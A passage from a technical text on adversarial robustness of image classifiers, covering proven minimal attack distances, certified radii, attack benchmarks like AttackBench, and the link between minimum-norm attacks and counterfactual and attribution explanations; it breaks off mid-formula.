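The distance an attack finds may be larger than the true minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the gap for a very small network. They used Reluplex, a program that either finds a change that fools the network within a given distance or proves that there is none. For each image and target class, they started with the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. They then repeatedly halved the interval between the largest distance ruled out and the smallest successful change, until it was narrower than 0.001.

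The Reluplex results are for L∞ and L1 distance, so they don't directly cover L2. Reluplex works with linear constraints and ReLU units, which can represent absolute values but not the squares in an L2 distance. Even L1 required an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels and slowed the search.

The network had three layers of 24 units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues tested it and an adversarially trained version on ten images, with all nine wrong classes as targets. In the table, the distances are averages over the cases in which Reluplex finished, and the last column averages the percentage reduction in each case:

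| Network and norm | Finished | Attack | Proven minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Leaving out the third row, which has only six cases, the attack's changes were on average about 6% to 12% longer than necessary. This may not hold for the unfinished cases. On the ordinary network, the average L∞ distance the attack found was 0.063 over all 90 cases but 0.042 over the 38 that finished, so the finished cases were mostly the ones with the closest errors. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack for L2, and it might do better with that norm, but the experiment can't confirm this.

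In many cases the error was also much larger than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's result. For one image of a 9, the gap on the adversarially trained network ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target. Gradient descent had first moved away from the closest adversarial example, then settled in a worse local minimum. A small initial step towards the true solution fixed this, but nobody running an attack knows that direction in advance. Random initial steps didn't help much, so repeated restarts give only limited confidence in the result.

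Proven minimum distances can also show whether a defence works or merely defeats current attacks. On the 35 cases that finished for both networks under L∞, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack gave a factor of 4.3, so the attack alone would have led to the right conclusion here. But adversarial training made the minimum shorter in 7 of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8%.

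The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this the first serious calculation of exact robustness, but says the method is slow and doesn't scale to large networks. Later work made it faster.

### Certified radii

Proving that model A is more robust than model B on a given input requires a lower bound on the distance to A's nearest error and an upper bound on the distance to B's. A proof that A has no error within 0.6 provides the first, and an attack that finds an error on B at 0.5 provides the second. If attacks found errors at 0.6 on A and 0.5 on B, those distances alone wouldn't prove that A is more robust, because the attack on A might have missed an error at 0.4.

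A certified radius is a distance within which a proof rules out every error. The first section showed how to derive one from a limit on how fast the scores can change. Randomised smoothing is another method, and it suits L2 particularly well. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the correct class has a probability p above one half of winning on a noisy copy, no L2 change shorter than

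σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most common answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

In the linear example, noise with σ = 0.5 makes the margin vary around 2 with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The margin stays positive with probability Φ(2/2.5) = Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This equals the true distance, as it does for any linear classifier and any σ.

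For a real network, p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. If all of 100,000 copies receive the right label, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. More noise raises this maximum radius but also makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, so a matching upper bound has to come from an attack on the smoothed classifier. Each decision by the smoothed classifier also requires running the network many times.

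### Scoring attacks against the best result found

Exact minima aren't available for most large networks, so Cinà and colleagues compare attacks with the best known result instead. Their benchmark, AttackBench, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and gave each one up to 2,000 queries per image. For every image, it keeps the shortest successful change that any attack found. The resulting robustness–perturbation curve is the empirical attack frontier, and the score of an attack on one network is

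(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero robust accuracy. A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the frontier. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores zero. Cinà and colleagues call this local optimality, and its average over several networks global optimality.

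The score depends on how much the distances vary between images as well as on the quality of the attack, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that the changes are within 9% of the shortest ones. Suppose the frontier consists of the distances for the two imaginary models from the first section, which were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.4 for model A, and 0, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48 for model B. An attack whose changes are all 25% too long scores 91% on model A but zero on model B, where even its shortest change, 0.525, is beyond the ε₀ of 0.48. The score is therefore better suited to ranking attacks on the same network than to comparing figures across networks.

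These are the L2 scores on five CIFAR-10 networks. The first had ordinary training, and the others use different defences. Every row gives one strong implementation of the attack:

| Attack | Ordinary | Certified defence | Training for unseen attacks | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training with extra images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN without rounding | 98.0% | 88.7% | 98.0% | 83.2% | 96.6% | 92.9% |
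| APGD | 97.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| APGD, targeted | 98.9% | 78.6% | 92.0% | 93.9% | 97.5% | 92.2% |
| PDGD | 97.9% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| FMN | 97.5% | 85.2% | 93.7% | 81.2% | 96.4% | 90.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.0% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| ALMA | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.5% | 37.6% | 98.4% | 76.0% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 95.6% | 75.4% |
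| DeepFool | 67.2% | 57.6% | 27.1% | 0.9% | 50.0% | 40.6% |

The first five attacks are close together, and DDN also came first on ImageNet. ALMA scored best or joint best on two networks but did poorly on two others. FAB was competitive everywhere except on the network with obfuscated gradients, where both FAB and DeepFool scored about 1%. Both attacks aim for a boundary estimated from the gradient, so a misleading gradient probably sends them too far. They still fooled this network nearly every time, which shows again that a high success rate doesn't guarantee small changes.

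The query limit puts Carlini and Wagner's attack at a disadvantage, because Cinà and colleagues had to fit its whole search for c into 2,000 queries. The attack's rank therefore reflects efficiency as well as final accuracy. Such a limit makes sense for comparing attacks but not for judging a defence. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

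The frontier is itself only an upper bound on the smallest distance. If every attack in the benchmark settles at the same local minimum, they all match the frontier but miss any closer misclassified point. The proven minima on the small MNIST network suggest this can happen, since gradient descent often missed them even with random starts.

### The same attack in different libraries

Cinà and colleagues ran the versions of each attack that several software libraries provide. Averaging the scores over the same five networks gives large differences for what is nominally one algorithm:

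| Implementation | Carlini and Wagner | FMN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Library | 81.8% | 90.8% |
| FMN's original code | – | 89.3% |
| Foolbox | 78.6% | 53.9% |
| CleverHans | 78.3% | – |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 69.4% | – |
| TorchAttacks | 64.8% | – |

On the network trained for unseen attacks, the scores for Carlini and Wagner's attack ranged from 44.8% to 95.2%, depending on the library. Choosing a different library could therefore change the score much more than choosing between the five leading attacks.

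Some of the causes are small. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one and uses up the query limit sooner. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox restarts APGD five times by default, while the original code starts it once. On ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9% for L2 in the Adversarial Library, which uses a scale-free version of the margin as its loss, and 36.2% in the original code, which used cross-entropy. Rounding to whole pixel levels lowers DDN's average from 92.9% to 88.5%. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. For example, the original code of the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes unless its initialisation produces a misclassified starting point for every image.

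The lowest scores may be unreliable. TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on the ordinary network, so it could only have recorded images that the network already misclassified. Its reported success rate was 5.2% and its score was 66.2%, but under the benchmark's definition an attack that finds no new errors should score zero.

### Combining attacks

No single attack in AttackBench matched the frontier on every network, so a robustness test should use several. Athalye and colleagues recommend averaging the best attack's result on each image, instead of reporting the attack with the best average. Scionis and colleagues built their 2026 evaluation around this idea and also considered how to divide a limited number of queries.

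They collected 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and used 17 of them to choose the attacks. The other 13 were for testing. The selection starts with no attacks and repeatedly buys the option that raises the average optimality score most per additional query. An option can be a longer run, a restart from a random point, or a run aimed at one of the nine most likely wrong classes. For L2, it divided the queries like this:

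| Total queries per image | ALMA | PDGD | APGDmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 4,300 | 2,700 |
| 12,000 | 3,000 | 6,100 | 2,900 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack wasn't in the pool. DDN and FMN received no queries, although DDN shared first place in AttackBench's ranking for CIFAR-10. An attack can be the best on its own and still add nothing to a group. Suppose that attack P finds distances of 0.40 and 0.60 on two images, Q finds 0.50 and 0.45, and R finds 0.42 and 0.50. R has the lowest average, but the smaller of P's and Q's distances on each image is 0.40 and 0.45, and adding R improves neither.

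Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench ranking. At AutoAttack's standard L2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet, robust accuracy under the 12,000-query ensemble was equal to or lower than under AutoAttack on all 13 test models, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The average difference was about 0.7 points on the eight CIFAR-10 models and 2.9 on the five ImageNet models, with a maximum of 4.8.

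However, none of those 13 models was trained for L2 robustness; twelve were trained for L∞ and one for L0. The collection includes four CIFAR-10 models trained for L2, all of which Scionis and colleagues used when choosing the attacks. On these, the ensemble and AutoAttack agreed to within 0.1 points. The results therefore give little reason to doubt AutoAttack's L2 figures for models trained to resist L2 changes, at least at the standard budget, but more reason to doubt its figures for models tested in a norm they weren't trained for.

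### A whole curve or a single budget

The choice of budget can matter more than a difference of 1.5 points. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten different L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. For example, at a budget of 0.5, a model trained for L∞ had 70.3% robust accuracy and one trained for L1, L2 and L∞ together had 58.9%. Above some larger budget, the second model has the higher robust accuracy.

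Scionis and colleagues rank models by the area under the whole curve, which avoids choosing a budget. They divide this area by the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best model for that image, and call the result the Defense Optimality Index. The same two models score almost the same on this index, with 59.5% for the first and 60.4% for the second.

The index still involves a choice about which distances matter. The area under a robustness–perturbation curve equals the mean distance, so a few images whose nearest errors are very far away can determine the ranking. In the first section, model A had a higher mean distance than model B because of a single input at 1.4. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small or large changes, and they recommend looking at the part of the curve that matters for the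 application.

They also suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new model with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, more queries on the new model can't reverse that order. This is a sensible rule for stopping a benchmark early, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower. Proving it would require a certified lower bound for the established model.

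Fixed-budget benchmarks have advantages. Athalye and colleagues ask defenders to make specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy for L∞ changes of up to 0.031 under full white-box access. Anyone can check such a claim, and one attack that succeeds on enough images refutes it. A fixed budget also saves computation when a model is weak, because the attack can stop working on an image once it has fooled the model. On the five ImageNet test models, AutoAttack used between 372 and 3,231 queries per image for L2, fewer than even the smallest ensemble. For L∞, AutoAttack was also slightly more accurate at its standard budgets. The 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 test models and was 0.2 points worse on average.

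Scionis and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack frontier and the index depend on which attacks and models are in the collection, so they fix and publish that collection to keep scores comparable. They add that building the ensembles required running every attack in the pool on the reference models, and the 12,000-query limit doesn't include those runs.

Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only gradient-based white-box attacks, so their ensembles can overestimate the robustness of a model with obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack has some protection against this because one of its four attacks, Square, doesn't use gradients. Scionis and colleagues could add gradient-free attacks to their pool, since their method needs only the distance each attack finds and a way to count its queries.

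## Using the smallest change to produce or score an explanation

The smallest change that alters a decision also shows which features the decision depended on. In the linear example, the shortest change lowers the two features by 0.24 and 0.32, so the decision was more sensitive to the second. Researchers have therefore adapted minimum-norm attacks to explain individual decisions, usually with a different distance. "Explanation-based distance" has no settled definition, and it can mean any of these:

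- the distance from an input to a counterfactual, a nearby input that would have received a different decision
- the length of the smallest change that alters the decision when only the features listed in an explanation may change
- the difference between two explanations, for example between the attribution maps of an image before and after a small change (an attribution map scores each pixel for its part in the decision)

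### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed an automated decision about them. For example, a bank could tell someone who earns £30,000 that it would have approved their loan if they had earned £45,000. They argued that this helps people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to know how the model works.

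To find the counterfactual x′, they minimise

d(x, x′) + λ(F(x′) − y′)²

where F is the model's score, y′ is the score the person wants and d is a distance. Carlini and Wagner minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), which has the same two parts:

| | Carlini and Wagner | Wachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | squared L2 norm | L1 norm, with each feature scaled by its usual spread |
| Output term | the margin, cut off at zero | squared gap between the score and the wanted score |
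| Weight on the output term | the smallest c that works | λ, raised until the score is close enough |
| Keeping inputs valid | change of variables | limits from the training data, and a separate run for each category |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam, from several random starts |

The squared gap gets flatter as the score approaches its target, so the search always stops slightly short. In the linear example, with the margin as the score, a target of 0 and the squared L2 distance, the change has length 0.32 for λ = 0.16, 0.385 for λ = 1 and 0.398 for λ = 10. It never reaches 0.4, whereas the change found with Carlini and Wagner's cut-off margin does. But the squared gap can pull the score toward a particular target from above or below, which a cut-off margin can't do.

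Wachter and colleagues also use local minima. They keep the best one as the main counterfactual, but the others can show the person different ways to change the decision.

They mainly change how distance is measured. They divide the size of the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and add up the results. If incomes typically differ from the middle by £10,000 and the number of open loans by one, a £10,000 change in income counts as much as a change of one loan. Minimising this weighted L1 norm tends to change few features, which makes the result easier to put into words.

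They demonstrated the effect with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score (LSAT) and their race. The predicted score is 0 for an average student. One white student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a predicted score of −0.57. These are the closest inputs with a predicted score of 0, with race held at one of its two valid values:

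| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared L2, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared L2, scaled | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| L1, scaled | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so unscaled L2 treats a large jump in the grade average as a small change. It suggests a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. Scaled L1 gives a one-sentence explanation: if the student's exam score were 34.9, their predicted score would be average.

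The counterfactuals for both black students in the example changed their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students didn't change race, even though the same network made the predictions. So a counterfactual can show that a feature matters, but a feature it leaves unchanged may matter too. The method also treats features as independent, so it ignores any effect that changing one would have on another in real life.

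### The Contrastive Explanations Method

A sentence about an exam score is easy to understand, but an L2 change spread over thousands of pixels isn't. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, adapted Carlini and Wagner's loss to produce changes that people can interpret. Their Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) looks for two things:

- a pertinent negative, the smallest addition to the input that would change its class
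- a pertinent positive, the smallest part of the input that would receive the same class on its own

They compare this to a diagnosis. A cough, a cold and a fever could mean flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The three symptoms are the pertinent positives, and sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives.

For a pertinent negative, CEM minimises

c·max(g(x + δ), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

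The first term is Carlini and Wagner's untargeted loss, including the confidence parameter κ. The next two terms form the elastic net, a distance that combines L1 and L2. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the L1 term outweighs the squared term for any pixel that changes by less than 0.1, which discourages faint changes to many pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder trained on ordinary images. It reproduces images poorly when they don't resemble its training data, so this term favours changes that keep the image similar to that data.

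CEM also restricts the direction of the change. On a digit with a black background, a pertinent negative can only brighten pixels, while a pertinent positive can only keep or dim pixels that are already lit. An ordinary attack can brighten some pixels and dim others in the same change.

In the linear example, raising either feature raises the margin, so no addition changes the class and there is no pertinent negative. The pertinent positive is the smallest part of (0.8, 0.9) that still reaches the boundary on its own. Under L2 this is (0.48, 0.64), where the margin is 1.44 + 2.56 − 4 = 0.

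The search for c also follows Carlini and Wagner's, with nine values and 1,000 iterations each. Each iteration ends with the same kind of proximal step as in the primal-dual attack, to handle the L1 term.

On MNIST, the pertinent negative for one image of a 3 was a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. For a 4, it was a line closing the top, which would make it a 9. Dhurandhar and colleagues judged by eye that the autoencoder improved many of the explanations, mostly by making the highlighted strokes thicker and more complete.

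They also explained a network that rated a company's invoices as low, medium or high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but was for a risky type of goods. CEM found that the closest change in class was to high risk, which would happen if the vendor were also on a list of forbidden parties. Experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 88.2% and 86.6% of the features offered as positive evidence by two established attribution methods, LRP and LIME, respectively. The 2.1-point gap between CEM and LRP amounts to about one invoice. The stronger result is that experts found the pertinent negatives useful, because the other methods had no equivalent.

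A third test used brain scans from people with and without autism. CEM's explanations fitted earlier findings about connections in the brain, but they covered only ten people, and the classifier was right 61% of the time on data split almost evenly between the two groups. Even a correct explanation of such a model is weak evidence about autism.

Dhurandhar and colleagues report that every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. The method keeps only results that meet these conditions, so this confirms that the optimisation worked but isn't independent evidence that the explanations are good.

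### Adding a perceptual distance

An autoencoder is hard to train well for large photographs. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, used the classifier's own intermediate layers instead. They minimise

(g(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖₂² + λ‖x′ − x‖₂²

where g is the margin, T is a target below zero, and Cₗ(x) is the output of layer l. The sum runs over a chosen set of layers and measures how much the change disturbs them. A tiny change to the pixels can grow from layer to layer until it overturns the decision, and this perceptual term penalises that growth.

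The method doesn't look for the nearest point on the boundary. Elliott and colleagues set T = −2 and λ = 1 in most tests. In the linear example, these settings without the perceptual term would give a change of length 0.77 and a final margin of −1.85, although a change of length 0.4 is enough to reach the boundary.

To turn the change into an attribution map, they average its squared size over the three colour channels at each pixel and usually blur the result. They then ran four standard tests:

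- Localisation draws a box around the largest highlighted region and counts an error if it doesn't match the object's true box well enough.
- Deletion greys out the highlighted pixels in order of importance and measures how fast the model's score falls.
- Insertion restores those pixels to a blurred image and measures how fast the score rises.
- The pointing game checks whether the most highlighted point is on the object.

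| Test | Without the perceptual term | With it | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 46% | 43% | 44% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

The perceptual term helped on all four tests. Multiplying the map by the gradient cut the localisation error further, to 41%. The comparison with other methods is less reliable for localisation, because Elliott and colleagues chose the layers using the first 1,000 of the 2,000 test images.

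Without the perceptual term, the method is close to an ordinary L2 attack, yet its localisation error was lower than that of several established methods, including Grad-CAM (48%). An adversarial change that looks like noise can therefore show where the object is, but it doesn't show what about the object mattered. Even with the perceptual term, the changes remained invisible to people.

### Are counterfactuals adversarial examples by another name?

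Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest change that DeepFool looks for as a counterfactual under a different name. Browne and Swift turn this into an argument about what makes something an explanation:

1. Both searches look for the closest input that the model assigns to a different class.
2. Choosing another distance doesn't make it a different kind of search.
3. So counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally the same.
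4. Yet a counterfactual about a loan explains the decision, and an adversarial image doesn't.
5. The difference must come from the features. Income means something to the applicant, whereas the redness of one pixel means nothing to a viewer.

Wachter and colleagues had explained step 4 differently. They said that attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread the change over many features, and that adversarial images don't describe a possible world because they lie just outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Some attacks change only one pixel, the sparsest possible change, and the result still explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since people have printed them, photographed the prints and fooled a classifier with the photos.

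They conclude that explaining image classifiers requires finding meaningful features inside the network. If one hidden unit responded reliably to hubcaps, for instance, we could explain a "building" label by saying that a stronger response from that unit would have changed it to "car". They note that researchers have found some units with clear meanings but that many others respond to unrelated things, such as both cats and cars.

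Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects to step 3. Even if a classifier is always right, we can start from a picture of a 3 and find the most similar picture that it labels 9. That picture is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because it really shows a 9. On this view, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. The same optimisation can produce both, just as setting a function's slope to zero finds both its maxima and its minima.

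He also rejects step 5, because each kind of example occurs with both kinds of data. Suppose a bank's model has learned that people with more pets repay their loans more often. An applicant who claims two extra pets has fooled the model by changing a meaningful feature. Conversely, other researchers have produced useful counterfactuals for images without first identifying meaningful units in the network.

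The same search usually gives misclassified images but sensible loan advice, and Freiesleben explains the difference by looking at the training data. Training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those from different classes are far apart. The closest image that the model labels differently is therefore probably one on which the model is unreliable. When data has only a few features, as in many tables, less of the space is far from the training examples, and methods for such data often add constraints that keep the counterfactual realistic.

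If an adversarial example has to be an error, the perfect classifier shows that "adversarial example" and "counterfactual" can't mean the same thing. But attacks don't check whether the model's new answer is an error. DeepFool stops when the model changes its answer, and DDN turned a 0 into a recognisable 6 on one robust network, which by Freiesleben's definition is a counterfactual and not an adversarial example. To apply his definition, we need to know the correct label of the altered input. For a loan, nobody may know whether the hypothetical applicant would have repaid. Browne and Swift go further and argue that decisions such as loans and parole have no independent correct answer to compare with the model's output. So the first two steps of their argument hold for the computation, but Freiesleben is right that it can produce different kinds of result.

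Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular counterfactual methods and attacks are equivalent. They also derived upper bounds on the distance between the solutions the two produce, and checked these bounds on several real datasets.

Freiesleben names a second, lesser difference, which matters when choosing an attack. An attacker can use an adversarial example that is further away than necessary, but a counterfactual should be the closest one, because a longer change may include irrelevant features. If a loan counterfactual raises the applicant's income and also changes their gender, gender looks like a cause even if the model ignores it. The curved example from the DeepFool section shows a milder version of this problem, since DeepFool's change of (0.25, −0.25) suggests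 that the two features matter equally, while the shortest change is (0.25, −0.125). Overshooting by a few percent in the right direction does little harm to an explanation, but an error in direction changes how much each feature appears to matter.

### Scoring an explanation with an attack

Many explanation methods rank features by importance, and their rankings often disagree. A common way to compare them is to remove the top-ranked features and see how much the model's score falls. For an image, "removing" a pixel usually means setting it to a reference value such as black. This changes nothing if the pixel is already black, so the test undervalues the pixels of a dark dog.

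Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, replaced removal with a minimum-norm attack. Let S be the set of features that an explanation lists as relevant. They measure two distances:

- the length of the smallest change that alters the decision when only features in S may change (lower is better)
- the length of the smallest change that alters it when only the remaining features may change (higher is better)

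If S contains the features that matter, a small change to them should be enough to alter the decision, and altering it while they stay fixed should take a large change to the other features.

In the linear example, changing only x₂ requires a change of 2/4 = 0.5, and changing only x₁ requires 2/3 ≈ 0.667:

| Feature listed as relevant | Smallest change to that feature | Smallest change to the other |
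|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| x₁ | 0.667 | 0.5 |

Naming x₂ scores better on both measures. For any linear classifier, as long as the change stays within the allowed range, the restricted distance is the margin divided by the length of the gradient over the features that may change. Listing the features with the steepest slopes is therefore best on both measures. On a neural network, the two measures can rank explanations differently.

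Hsieh and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) under the L2 norm, with a binary search for the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. After every step, they set the change to zero for all frozen features. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack freezes pixels in a similar way, but selects them as part of the attack.

Most explanations score every feature instead of selecting a set, so Hsieh and colleagues take the top 5% of features, then the top 10%, and so on up to 45%. They plot the measured distance against the size of the set and report the area under the curve, averaged over 100 examples.

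### An explanation built for the score

They also designed an explanation method, Greedy-AS, to do well on these measures. It builds S step by step:

1. Start with no features in S.
2. Draw random subsets of the features not yet in S, add each subset to S in turn, and measure the restricted distance.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the distance from which features were in the subset. Each coefficient estimates a feature's average contribution.
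4. Add the 5% of features with the best coefficients to S, and repeat from step 2 until S is large enough.

Testing one feature at a time would be simpler, but a single pixel often has no visible effect until others change with it. On MNIST, a version that tested pixels individually scored 171.56 on the relevant features, compared with 82.81 for Greedy-AS. However, each regression takes at least half a million gradient computations, because it uses 5,000 subsets and each subset needs a 100-step attack.

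The comparison included several other methods. Plain gradients rank features by the slope of the model's output. Integrated gradients add up slopes along a path from a reference input, and expected gradients average this over many references. SHAP estimates a feature's average effect across combinations of the other features. Black-box meaningful perturbation (BBMP) looks for a region whose removal changes the prediction. These are the areas under the curves:

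| Explanation | MNIST, relevant features (lower is better) | MNIST, the rest (higher is better) | ImageNet, relevant features (lower is better) | ImageNet, the rest (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| Expected gradients | 91.05 | 93.24 | 48.82 | 26.88 |
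| Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual | 102.81 | 69.88 | 46.10 | 27.12 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| BBMP | 176.61 | 78.58 | 158.01 | 21.56 |
| Random ranking | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Greedy-AS came first in every column, as expected, since it optimises these measures. Plain gradients did surprisingly well for such a simple method. Hsieh and colleagues suspect this is because gradients need no reference value. Another possible reason is that, in the linear case, the steepest slopes give the best possible score.

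On ImageNet, a random ranking scored better on the relevant features than SHAP and BBMP. Those methods may have picked the wrong pixels, but the measure may also give better scores to scattered pixels than to a compact region, since a random 20% of an image is likely to include some sensitive pixels from every part of it.

An explanation can also score poorly because it measures something other than how easily each feature can change the decision. In the linear example, the input (0.95, 0.5) has a margin of 0.85. Compared with a reference of zero, x₁ adds 2.85 to the margin and x₂ adds 2, so a method using this reference ranks x₁ first. Reaching the decision boundary takes a change of about 0.21 in x₂ alone or about 0.28 in x₁ alone, so the attack-based measures favour x₂. Both rankings are correct, because the first orders features by their contribution to the margin and the second by how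 small a change in each one alters the decision.

Hsieh and colleagues tested Greedy-AS on criteria it hadn't optimised, using deletion and insertion tests that replaced features with random values. Greedy-AS came first on both tests for MNIST and for a text classifier. On ImageNet it came first on insertion, but SHAP did much better on deletion, scoring 143.27 against 219.52 (lower is better). Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP had picked pixels that are easy to exploit but carry no meaning. Greedy-AS could have the same weakness because it searches for the features most vulnerable to an attack, though they consider the regions it highlights meaningful.

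Its highlighted regions include background pixels, much like CEM's pertinent negatives. A targeted version can also explain why the model chose one class over another. To show why a 7 isn't a 9, it highlights the empty area at the upper left, where a stroke would complete the 9. To show why the 7 isn't a 2, it highlights the lower right, where a 2 has its horizontal stroke.

For text, the attack changes the vectors that represent words inside the classifier, and the altered vectors needn't correspond to any real word. The score measures how sensitive the model is to changes in the vector at a word's position in the sentence. It doesn't show that replacing the word with another real word would change the label.

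### Could a weak attack rank explanations wrongly?

All these distances are upper bounds, because they come from an attack. Hsieh and colleagues consider such bounds reasonably tight, and they tuned PGD to make them as tight as possible. But even when the average error is small, explanations can be ranked wrongly if the attack overestimates the distance more for one explanation's features than for another's.

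In the linear example, the true distances are 0.5 and 0.667. An attack that found the exact minimum for x₁ would reverse the ranking only if its change for x₂ were more than a third too long. An error that large is possible. In the tests with proven minima, the changes found were about a tenth too long on average, and some were much worse. Those tests used a different attack and different norms, so they give only a rough idea of the error here.

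By that standard, only some of the differences in the table are reliable. BBMP's score for the relevant features on MNIST is nearly twice that of plain gradients, and a difference in attack error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On ImageNet, Greedy-AS leads plain gradients by only 3.5% on the relevant features. Hsieh and colleagues tested their method's advantage for statistical significance, but such tests address random variation between examples and can't detect an attack that consistently does worse on one kind of feature set.

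The two measures also respond differently to a weak attack, which finds changes that are longer than necessary. When the attack changes the relevant features, the extra length makes the explanation look worse than it is, so a low score is solid evidence that the explanation is good. When it changes the remaining features, the explanation looks better than it is, because fixing the relevant features seems to have protected the decision. Greedy-AS maximises this second distance, so it may partly be selecting sets of features on which PGD performs badly. Scoring the result with PGD would then reward the same error. This error is unlikely to account for all of Greedy-AS's success, because it also does well on the insertion and deletion tests, which don't use an attack.

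Running a different attack, such as DDN or FMN, on the same sets of features would be a more direct check. The existing results can also be checked against each other without running another attack. Any change confined to the top 5% of features is also allowed when the top 10% may change, so the true distance for the relevant features can't rise as the set grows. If the measured distance does rise, the attack missed a smaller change that causes an error, and the change found for the smaller set can replace the larger set's result.

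Neither check proves that one explanation scores better than another, because a proof also needs a certified lower bound, as it does when comparing two models. Hsieh and colleagues considered methods that provide such bounds but decided against them because they are too slow and often give much looser estimates.

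## Measuring how far an explanation can be moved

The attacks in the last section change the classifier's decision, even when they are used to score an explanation, but an attack can also change the explanation while keeping the decision the same. Suppose a classifier labels a tissue image malignant, and a doctor biopsies the area that the attribution map highlights. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, worried that an almost identical image, also labelled malignant, could have a map that highlights a different area. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit them with the first attack of this kind.

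### Fixed budget or smallest change

Write A(x) for the attribution map of an input x, and D for a distance between two maps. With a fixed budget, the attack solves

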